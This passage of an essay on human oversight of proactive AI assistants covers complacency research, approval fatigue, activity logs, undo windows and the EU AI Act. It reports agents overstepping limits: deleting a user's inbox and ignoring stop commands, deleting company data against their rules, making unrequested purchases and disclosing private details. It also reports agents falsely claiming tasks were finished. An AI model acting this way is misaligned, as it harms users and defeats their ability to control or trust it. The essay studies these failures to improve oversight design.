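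In *Safety Recommendation* (2014), issued after the Asiana crash, the NTSB asked the airline to reinforce the practice of calling out mode selections and to let pilots fly by hand more often. Callouts are a simple fix for a display that people don't watch, because the other pilot hears which mode was selected. On Flight 214, the captain didn't announce the mode he had chosen, and his instructor was probably busy with the flaps at the time.

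Some of aviation's remedies would be easy to copy. Developers can update an assistant's software overnight, much faster than Boeing could redesign a cockpit. They could cut the number of settings, announce any change in what the assistant will do unasked, and show its next planned actions. Training and a colleague who listens for callouts would be harder to supply. Woods and Sarter found that even airlines tend to use better training methods to shorten courses instead of making pilots more skilled, and few people would take a course before letting an assistant handle their invoices.

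## Whether people keep checking an assistant that is usually right

Pilots sit in front of their displays for the whole flight, even if they miss things on them, but the user of an assistant has to decide whether to look at all. Each invoice the assistant gets right gives the user less reason to check. Some of this drop in checking is sensible, because checking takes time that would be wasted if the assistant were perfect. Calling a user complacent therefore requires first saying how much checking would have been right.

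### When checking less makes sense

A check is worth making if the harm it should prevent, on average, exceeds the effort, which is the same comparison an assistant can use to decide whether to ask. In the invented invoice example, noticing a wrong invoice saves the illustrator 190 points. If reading an invoice takes effort worth 1 point, checking is worthwhile as long as the assistant gets more than one invoice in 190 wrong. For an archived newsletter, where the same effort might save only 2 points by catching a mistake, checking is worthwhile only if the assistant is wrong more than half the time. An illustrator who stops looking at archived newsletters after a week but reads every invoice for years is therefore checking about the right amount.

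It is hard to know when the assistant has become reliable enough. An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time has a better than one in three chance of getting fifty invoices in a row right, so a run like that doesn't prove it is reliable. To be 95% confident that it makes fewer than one mistake in 190, the illustrator would need to see about 570 correct actions in a row. At 200 actions a year, that would take nearly three years, and the illustrator would have to actually check each action.

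### Steady automation and busy people

People in laboratories relax much sooner than that. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The researchers measured how often participants caught the malfunctions that the system missed.

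For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose system had a variable one.

Some of the constant systems were constantly poor, so the experiment shows that people relax with automation that behaves consistently, which is slightly different from relaxing because it is good. An assistant that gets the same share of invoices right every month would be consistent in this sense, at least until a software update changed that share.

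The effect also depended on what else people had to do. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. Similarly, in an earlier air traffic control simulation, people with a computer aid that flagged possible conflicts were no worse than people without one at spotting the conflicts the aid missed.

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents every day. Ten said they often watch an agent work to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But 11 said they switch to other work while they wait, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Several found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow. One person without a technical background couldn't evaluate it at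 all and said, "I basically trust it."

These people had started the agent themselves a few minutes earlier and were waiting for the result. A proactive assistant may start while its user is asleep or in a meeting, so the user's attention is elsewhere from the beginning.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that experts as well as novices become complacent about automation, and that practice alone doesn't prevent it.

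### Harder recoveries as automation does more

Human-factors researchers have also tested Bainbridge's argument that people lose track of a job they have left to a machine. They call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments examined how the problem grows with the degree of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one stage of a task or took over later stages. The stages are, in order, gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

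The table gives average rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. A positive number means the measure rose with the degree of automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what was going on | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

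More automation therefore made normal work better and easier but made recovery from breakdowns worse. The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also helped to choose or carry out an action. In these experiments, automation's correlation with normal performance rose to +0.68, and its correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. One explanation is that people who choose an action themselves stay aware of the situation.

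For an assistant, the corresponding step is going from alerting the illustrator about a missing invoice to drafting one. If the finding carries over, a user could partly lose track of the billing at the prepare level, well before the assistant sends anything by itself. The −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, though, because the other four didn't measure recovery after a breakdown.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. The trade-off did not look different in the three experiments that used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces. They think complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory results.

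The breakdowns in these experiments were also complete, and people had to take over by hand. The illustrator would soon find out if an assistant stopped working altogether, but one wrong invoice from an assistant that kept working would be harder to notice.

### Is complacency more than a label?

Some researchers in the same field think the word "complacency" explains nothing. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They object that it replaces one broad label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. They also argue that no evidence could prove it false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

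Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeats a complaint by John Flach that explanations based on complacency are circular. Operators are said to have lost track of the situation because they were complacent, but the evidence that they were complacent is that they lost track. Dekker regards this judgment as hindsight from people who know more than the operator did at the time, and he objects to courts and accident investigators using this kind of language to accuse people.

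Dekker credits Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki with showing, in 2000, that complacency is "nonsense". They argued that missing a failure doesn't prove someone checked too little. A person with several tasks has to divide their attention, and even if they divide it perfectly, some failures will happen while they are looking elsewhere. If the illustrator sensibly checks one in four of the assistant's low-stakes actions, they will still miss about three quarters of the mistakes in such actions.

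To show that people are complacent, a researcher needs to know the best rate of checking. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works this out for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. In that model, the best strategy is the same whether the automation is reliable or not. Measured against this model, people in an earlier experiment who had constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the idea that they were growing complacent.

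Defenders of the field's related concepts, such as situation awareness and trust in automation, have replied that many experiments support these concepts and that researchers can define each one by how they measure it. This reply works fairly well for the 1993 experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues set the automation's reliability themselves and then counted the failures people caught, so the result isn't circular. But they didn't measure whether people checked less than they should have, given their other tasks.

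Dekker and Hollnagel suggest that researchers should study what people do and worry less about inferring their states of mind. This is good advice for AI assistants too. A developer needs to know what share of wrong actions users catch, not whether the users who miss them are complacent. Focusing on behavior also makes it harder to blame the illustrator, because if most people stop catching mistakes after a long run of good results, a developer who relies on them to do so has made a design error.

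### Confident programmers and hidden mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured what people did, which errors they caught and how well they thought they had done. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking a system's work at the start and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

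For the main experiment, 36 people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code straight into the file, and a set of automatic checks then had to pass before the participant could hand the work over. Each person met three kinds of result, twice each:

- The code was correct.
- The code was wrong, the checks failed, and a comment explained the problem.
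- The code was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers call this a silent defect.

The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could reread the full requirements, run the code on their own examples, question the agent or edit the code.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, while rerunning the example supplied with the task might not.

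Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The other attempts stopped at different points:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
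| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Very few people simply accepted the agent's code, and in 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than they had to, so laziness is a poor explanation. Often they reran an example that already worked, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. An illustrator might likewise confirm that an invoice's total adds up and the address is right, without learning anything about the favour.

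The participants mostly didn't know they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. A developer would therefore learn very little from asking users whether they were checking their assistant's work.

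People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a slightly better guide to whether they had caught a defect, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they caught.

Time was more informative. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that checking more slowly would have doubled anyone's success. But on the tasks where people dealt with the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which fits with stopping to read and think. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish people who caught a defect from those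 who missed it.

Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who know a subject well are apparently better at checking an agent's work in it, which is mildly encouraging for the illustrator, who knows their own clients better than anyone.

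The overall figure, 28 out of 71, depends heavily on which mistakes the researchers chose. Participants resolved 75% of the silent defects in the refund task but only 8% in another task. Easier defects would have produced a much higher average, so the figure is not a general rate at which people catch an agent's errors.

### How long does a visible mistake keep people alert?

If an obvious failure makes people check more carefully, an assistant that sometimes fails visibly might be safer than one that seems perfect. The experiment gives slight evidence of this effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to make them check less carefully again.

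But only six participants had a correct task in between, and they supplied all 11 of those results. If the 11 are treated as independent tries, one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 41%. If participants had resolved one more of the 11, a simple test on the tasks would no longer show a statistically significant difference. The paper also reports a 40% success rate across 35 tasks after a visible failure, which is 14 successes, but these two groups add up to 13, leaving one unaccounted for.

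The tasks also differed in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for this, but they call the result suggestive. Overall, a visible failure made no difference, since people resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before one and 40% of those that came after.

A stronger pattern was that participants resolved more silent defects after seeing how their solutions to the first three tasks had done. They resolved 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. About nine in ten did some extra checking in both rounds, but second-round checks more often led them to recognise the defect. One participant said that failing a task they thought had gone well made them suspect a trap.

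Everyone saw their results, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from practice. The comparison still suggests that people benefit from learning about the mistakes they missed. Users of real assistants are rarely told about them. If the editor doesn't mention the invoice for the favour, the illustrator goes on believing that their checks work.

### How developers check agents at work

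Programmers with real deadlines seem to take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at least weekly, and 12 used them daily.

They did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, or broke the job into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Some relied on cues such as an unusually long run, which suggested that the agent had gone wrong. Afterwards they reviewed the result, but there was often too much code to read closely, and they had to review it again after every correction the agent made.

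Many developers saved time by relying on the agreed plan, on passing tests or on a quick look at the agent's summary instead of reading the code. Some also trusted the agent more when they knew less. One developer using an unfamiliar software library said, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another ran the same request through two different agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Comparing agents helps only if they don't make the same mistake. With the March cover they probably would, because both would read the same misleading records.

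The passing tests are a particular concern because every silent defect in Dissanayake's experiment passed the checks. But one developer read and approved every line of any code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes that they needed only for a demonstration. These habits roughly follow the rule about costs and benefits, under which people check more closely when a mistake would have serious consequences.

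The interviews can't show how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most participants were at well-resourced firms where agents' running costs hardly mattered. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may explain why they saw little need to watch them. Agents have improved a great deal since summer 2025 and now take on much longer jobs, so developers may check them differently today.

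### Anthropic's records of approvals and interruptions

Usage records don't rely on people remembering their own habits correctly. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. Users can approve each action before it happens or let the agent work on its own, and they can interrupt it at any time.

As people gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. On its own, this could mean that people stop paying attention. Gomes and McPeak, of the coding-tool company Cursor, write that people stop reading approval requests carefully after seeing enough of them.

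Experienced users interrupt Claude more often than newer users do, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to a change in strategy, from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

This is good evidence against the simplest account, that people gradually stop supervising an agent that usually does well. It doesn't show that they catch a larger share of its mistakes, because the data count interruptions, not errors. In an invented example, a new user sets easy tasks, so 10 turns in 100 go wrong, and interrupts 5 times, catching a mistake each time. An experienced user sets harder tasks, so 25 turns in 100 go wrong, and interrupts 9 times, also catching a mistake each time. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but catches only 36% of the mistakes, compared with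 the new user's 50%.

Experienced users might also interrupt when the agent has made no error, because they have thought of something better. People who dislike an agent tend to stop using it, so the users who reach hundreds of sessions may have been unusually attentive from the start. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time and have someone independently judge the agent's work, including turns nobody interrupted.

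Even then, the findings might not apply to personal assistants. Someone using Claude Code has usually sat down to write software and is waiting for the result, so they have a reason to watch and are already at a screen where they can.

### When nobody asked for the work

The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* and the users in the interviews had all asked the agent for the code. None of these studies measures how often people notice an action they never requested.

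The closest evidence concerns choices an agent makes within a requested task. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side chat that lists decisions an agent is making while it works. In a study with 16 people, it helped participants notice choices they had never specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. They also felt more involved in the agent's work, but their mental workload increased. Evidently, people can notice more of what an agent decides for them when something points it out, though these participants had the list in front of them at the time.

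Dissanayake's participants missed many silent defects even though they could compare the code with written requirements and had to declare it finished. Someone whose assistant acts unasked has no such requirements or endpoint, so they may catch even fewer mistakes.

However, the researchers designed those defects to be hard to see, whereas the illustrator would recognise a bill for the favour at once if they looked at it and thought of the editor. Nearly everyone in the programming study looked, and many failed to see what was wrong. With unrequested actions, most mistakes may instead go uncorrected because nobody looked. Better explanations would help people who look but miss the problem, but they would do little when nobody looks.

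Researchers could test whether people keep checking by planting the same harmless mistake, with participants' prior consent, both in tasks the participants requested and in tasks the assistant started itself. The test would need to run for weeks to show whether people still check the assistant's work after its hundredth correct action.

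## Whether approvals, activity logs and undo let users correct mistakes

A user who has stopped checking routinely may still catch a wrong action. The assistant may ask for approval first, or the user may see the action afterwards in a notification or activity log, and may be able to reverse it with an undo button. All of these require the user to do something. The illustrator has to read the approval request and remember the coffee, or open the log before the editor opens her email.

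### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. The high rate could be a sign of approval fatigue, or it could mean that most requests are fine. Suppose two people each get 100 requests, five of them wrong, and each refuses seven. One reads carefully and refuses all five wrong requests, plus two good ones. The other refuses seven at random and on average catches only 7% of the wrong ones. Both approve 93% of requests, so a developer can't tell them apart without knowing which requests they should have refused.

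In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the list of permissions that Android phones then displayed before a user installed an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during an installation, and 3% of those surveyed could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. So even users who looked at the list often couldn't judge what they were agreeing to.

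People don't ignore every warning, though. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and phishing. They clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, but only 33% of Firefox's. Part of the reason may be that Firefox remembered users' exceptions, so they saw fewer repeat warnings. Clicking past a certificate warning is often harmless, so these rates, like Anthropic's 93%, don't show how often people made a mistake.

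Repetition does seem to make people less attentive. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that people heeded warnings less over three weeks of seeing them. The decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance. A developer could easily vary approval requests in the same way, but a new colour would only get the illustrator to look at the invoice, and they would still have to think of the favour.

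*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people worked with an agent on everyday tasks that a personal assistant might handle, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent drew up a plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. Taking part in the execution helped when the plan was good, but people easily trusted plans that were plausible but wrong.

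### Asking only about sensitive steps

If people have limited patience for approvals, developers can ask for fewer so that each gets more attention. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that it cut permission requests by 84% in its own use of Claude Code by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and websites it can reach. Someone who gives ten minutes a week to 200 requests has three seconds for each. With 84% fewer requests, they would have about 19 seconds, enough to read a short invoice.

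Deciding which steps are sensitive is difficult. Claude Code's auto mode gives part of this job to another model, which screens actions and blocks those that seem to exceed what the user allowed. In a set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the screening model missed 17%. A tired person may well miss more, but the set was small, and the model's only evidence of what the user allowed is what the user has written down.

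An agent can also make a mistake at a step that seems harmless, and the mistake may be hard to spot when the user is later asked for approval. In November 2026, the investor Matt Smith gave an agent a photo of his shopping list and then checked out the cart it had filled. The cart contained four cartons of 18 eggs, although eggs weren't on the list, as Landymore reported in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (2026). Smith had approved the purchase in the ordinary sense. Adding an item to a cart doesn't warrant an approval request, since nobody has paid yet. But the checkout page could have shown items that weren't on the list first, so that Smith didn't have to look for them.

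With this kind of prompt, the assistant asks the user about the part of the action that goes beyond their request, so it suits the consent view too. Such a prompt is harder to design for an unrequested invoice, where the user requested no part of the action.

### The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email

An approval rule also fails if the agent loses track of it. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described in posts on X how this happened to her in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and, according to Krebs on Security (2026), acts proactively.

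She had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, and it had worked well. She then gave it access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation. The condensed record left out the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting email in bulk.

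Yue had authorised the agent to read her email and make suggestions. She found out it was deleting email because she was following its messages on her phone. She told it several times to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the Mac mini hosting it to shut it down. According to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, she called the incident a "rookie mistake". Axios describes the loss as files from her Mac, but Yue's own account concerns email.

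It isn't clear how much she got back. Gmail, for example, keeps deleted messages for 30 days, so someone in her position could probably restore most of them unless the agent had also emptied the bin. They would still have to separate the messages they wanted to keep from the ones they had meant to delete.

Yue had asked for help with her inbox, so her agent wasn't acting on a guess about what she wanted. Her case is still informative about approvals because she took the precautions a careful user should take. She tested the agent first, told it to ask, and watched it. Her instruction failed because it was only text in the conversation. If the email service had given the agent read access alone, losing the instruction would have done no damage. Meta's Sentinel and the permissions ledger proposed by Tang and colleagues keep the rule outside the agent for this reason.

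Her stop command had the same flaw, because it went to the agent as another message. A stop button needs to cut off the agent's access directly and work from a phone.

Sometimes a user who is watching an agent still can't react in time. ICAEW, the accountancy body, describes how Jeremy Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, was monitoring a coding agent when it deleted company data in nine seconds, too quickly for him to stop it. The agent's written rules prohibited certain destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had violated every principle it was given. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce one like it without reliable access to why it acted.

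### Making people think before they approve

Some researchers have tried to make approval more thoughtful instead of rarer. They use forcing functions, which are features that make a person stop and think before accepting a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make meals lower in carbohydrates by replacing an ingredient. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong. For some participants, the suggestion came with an explanation or a statement of how confident the AI was. Others met one of three forcing functions:

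- They made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the AI's.
- They had to wait before the suggestion appeared.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked to ask for it.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when forcing functions made them think than when they were given simple explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so forcing functions may be least helpful to the people most inclined to avoid it.

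A meal is also easier to check than the invoice, because anyone who stops to think can compare the ingredients on the screen. The illustrator has to recall information that isn't on the screen, so committing to their own answer would probably help them more than a simple delay.

Researchers have more recently tried to get people thinking without slowing them down. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had an AI predict what a person would choose and explain how its own choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved later decisions made without the AI, compared with explanations that only defended the AI's choice. They didn't make assisted decisions less accurate. An assistant could do something similar with the March cover: "You may have left this unbilled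 on purpose. I think you forgot, because you billed every earlier cover." The first sentence gives the illustrator a reason to search their memory. But the assistant has to think of that possibility first, and the experiment didn't test requests to approve an action.

If a forcing function adds ten seconds to each question, it adds about 33 minutes a year for 200 questions, which most people would accept, but more than 20 hours for 7,300.

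How much users will resent the extra effort is harder to predict. Glossy reports an Ipsos finding that most consumers want to approve every purchase. A Bain survey that University at Buffalo (2026) cites similarly found that most wouldn't want an agent to complete a purchase by itself. Yet Buçinca's participants disliked the designs that made them think hardest. People may want the final say without having to do much work for it. Purchases are probably the best place to require that work, because most people make few in a day and a mistake costs them money.

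### Who reads the log, and when?

An activity log helps users only if they open it and recognise a wrong entry before the harm is done. Muse and Dots both let people review what their assistant has done, but people may not do so often. Mozilla's YouTube volunteers rarely pressed the rejection button, even with the video right in front of them.

Notifications reach people who wouldn't open a log. In *An In-Situ Study of Mobile Phone Notifications* (2014), Pielot, Church and de Oliveira followed 15 people for a week. Participants received an average of 63.5 notifications a day and typically viewed them within minutes, even with their phones on silent. Viewing an assistant's notifications that quickly would let users catch many mistakes. But the notifications in the study came mostly from messaging apps and email, and participants said they felt social pressure to respond. A notification that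 an assistant has sent an invoice wouldn't create that pressure and would arrive among more than sixty others a day, so users may not view it as quickly.

Summarizing an assistant's actions a few times a day might work better than sending a notification for each one. *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with 237 people. Those who got their notifications in three batches a day reported feeling more attentive and less stressed than those who got them as usual. People who got none felt more anxious. The researchers didn't measure whether people catch errors in a batch. A summary also arrives hours after some of the actions it lists, and that delay matters much more for an email than for a calendar entry.

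In the cases that reach the news, users often learn of a mistake from its consequences. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a stranger was outside his house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted the man's offer, given him Robb's address and told him "Yep, I'm here!" when he arrived. Sellers normally tell buyers where to collect an item, but Robb would hardly have predicted from his request that Muse would arrange a visit without telling him. A notification when Muse accepted the offer would have given him time to respond.

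News stories like Robb's can't show how often logs and notifications work, because they leave out mistakes that nobody discovered and most mistakes that someone caught in time from a log.

Even a user who reads the log may not learn what an agent did or why. When Smith asked why his agent had bought four cartons of eggs, it could find no note explaining the choice. It then suggested that it had misread the egg line on his list, and Smith had to point out that the list had no such line. An agent's account of what it did can be wrong too. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, describes a two-week trial in which 20 researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts and access to files. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A trustworthy log therefore has to come from the software that carries out the actions,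 and the agent's explanation can at most supplement it.

Banks and shops may need the log as well. Aashis Luitel gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). Someone tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the customer's account, the agent provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

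The shop accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token, a digital pass that the customer may have approved weeks earlier. The ban on buying stayed in the agent provider's system. Luitel wants the provider to turn each request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as "no purchase", and to show them to the user before the agent starts. The provider would then sign a record linking the account, the agent and the task, which could be used both to prevent disputes and to settle them. Software would check the limits before each action, and with those checks the shop could have refused the order.

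In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents that act for a user to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the US standards agency, NIST, to work on ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require companies to link their records.

A record of limits set task by task does not cover unrequested actions, because the user set no task. The system would have to fall back on general permissions, which is where the trouble with the March cover began.

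### How long users have to undo an action

Undo is the last safeguard, and how well it works depends on the kind of action.

| Action | How far the user can reverse it | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | Completely, by deleting it | Until someone sends it |
| Calendar change | Completely if the entry is private; guests may already have seen an invitation | Usually until the event, less if others rearrange their plans |
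| Sent email | Hardly at all; an apology is possible | Up to 30 seconds with Gmail's "Undo Send" |
| Purchase | Often, by cancelling or returning it, sometimes for a fee | Until dispatch, then as long as the returns policy or the law allows |
| Deletion | Completely if the service keeps a copy | 30 days for email in Gmail's bin, and no time at all for data without a backup |
| Disclosure | The user can remove the message but can't make people forget it | Until someone reads it |

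Shane Mac, a tech founder and investor, had an agent, a Grok Bot, that posted his personal bank balances and a detailed list of his spending to a company Slack channel under his name. When he complained, the agent offered to delete the post if it was still up (Tangermann, 2026, *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank Balances*). Deleting the post would have kept later readers from seeing it, but any colleague who had already read it would still know how much he had in the bank. Robb likewise couldn't take back his address, though he and the buyer made amends.

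Undo can also fail when the action affects someone else's account. TechRadar reports that a man named Andrew asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent did so by removing another person from the list. When Andrew asked it to put that person back, it replied, "Bad news — I can't add them back". An undo button on Andrew's phone could not have restored the person's place either, and that person might never find out why they lost it.

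An undo period only helps if the user notices the mistake before it ends. Suppose the illustrator reads the assistant's log once a week and recognises every mistake in it, and that mistakes happen at random times. If deleted emails can be restored for 30 days, they can recover every email the assistant wrongly deleted. If a restaurant allows free cancellation for 24 hours, they can cancel only one mistaken booking in seven without charge, on average. If a sent email can be recalled for 30 seconds, they will almost never see the mistake in time. Reading the log every day would let them cancel all of the bookings, but they would still almost never be able to recall a sent email. A developer who calls an action reversible should therefore say how soon the user has to notice a mistake.

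Developers can give users more time to undo an action by delaying it. Gmail's "Undo Send" works this way, holding a message for a few seconds before sending it. An assistant that prepares an invoice for an illustrator without being asked could hold it for a day and mention it in the next summary. Nobody is waiting for the invoice, so the delay would do little harm. But if the illustrator doesn't read the summary, the invoice goes out anyway. The assistant could instead hold the invoice until the illustrator has opened it, but that is much the same as asking for approval.

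### The swimsuit, and who pays for unwanted purchases

InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (October 2026), a Ukrainian news report based on another outlet's story, described an unrequested purchase. Annika Benning had returned a swimsuit and authorised her agent only to search for a replacement. The agent ordered one, paid for it with the refund and skipped the usual confirmation step. It isn't clear how Benning discovered the order, or whether she cancelled it, returned the swimsuit or got her money back.

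Without those details, the case shows only that a confirmation step can fail to appear. In a better-documented case from 2025, a Washington Post reporter asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen and had them delivered, for $31.43. He wrote in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) that he had never asked it to buy them. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before buying anything, and it acknowledged the failure, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Newer agents should skip confirmation less often, but when they do, the user has no chance to refuse the action beforehand.

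The user will often bear the loss, at least at first. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who heads an identity-verification company, says that banks hold customers responsible for purchases by an AI they authorised to act, much as if they had lent a card to a friend. Shops may take the same position. According to Glossy, Target has notified customers that purchases made through Google's Gemini are "considered transactions authorized by you".

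US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority to do so. An agent with permission to shop arguably has apparent authority, even when it buys the wrong thing. Federal debit card rules similarly don't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person could no longer make transfers. Lawmakers wrote these rules with people in mind, and it isn't settled how they apply to software. A speaker quoted by Fortune (2026) called liability "wide open right now" and said companies were negotiating it among themselves.

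A user is often more likely to get a refund from the shop than to win a dispute with the bank. Maher, another person in the same article, said that if an agent bought him an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would probably complain to Gap and expect his money back, regardless of the terms and conditions. A shop that wants to keep a loyal customer has a reason to agree. In the European Union, a buyer can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, whether a person or an agent placed the order. The right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly or a hotel room for a fixed date. The United States has no general right to withdraw from online purchases.

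Consumer law is stricter about agents that belong to shops. Which?, the British consumer organisation, reports that the UK's competition regulator has confirmed that information from a retailer's agent about prices, products and rights must be accurate. This requirement protects customers misled by a shop's agent, but it helps less when a user's own assistant has the right price and wrongly infers that the user wants the product.

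Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*, reports that a coalition of global banks believes shopping agents risk getting ahead of consumer protections. In the meantime, Painter recommends giving an agent read-only access, or a separate bank account with a limited balance and real-time alerts. The separate account is more useful for a proactive assistant because it limits the loss even if the user notices nothing. According to Kiplinger, American Express is currently the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases.

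### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

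- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for signs that it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

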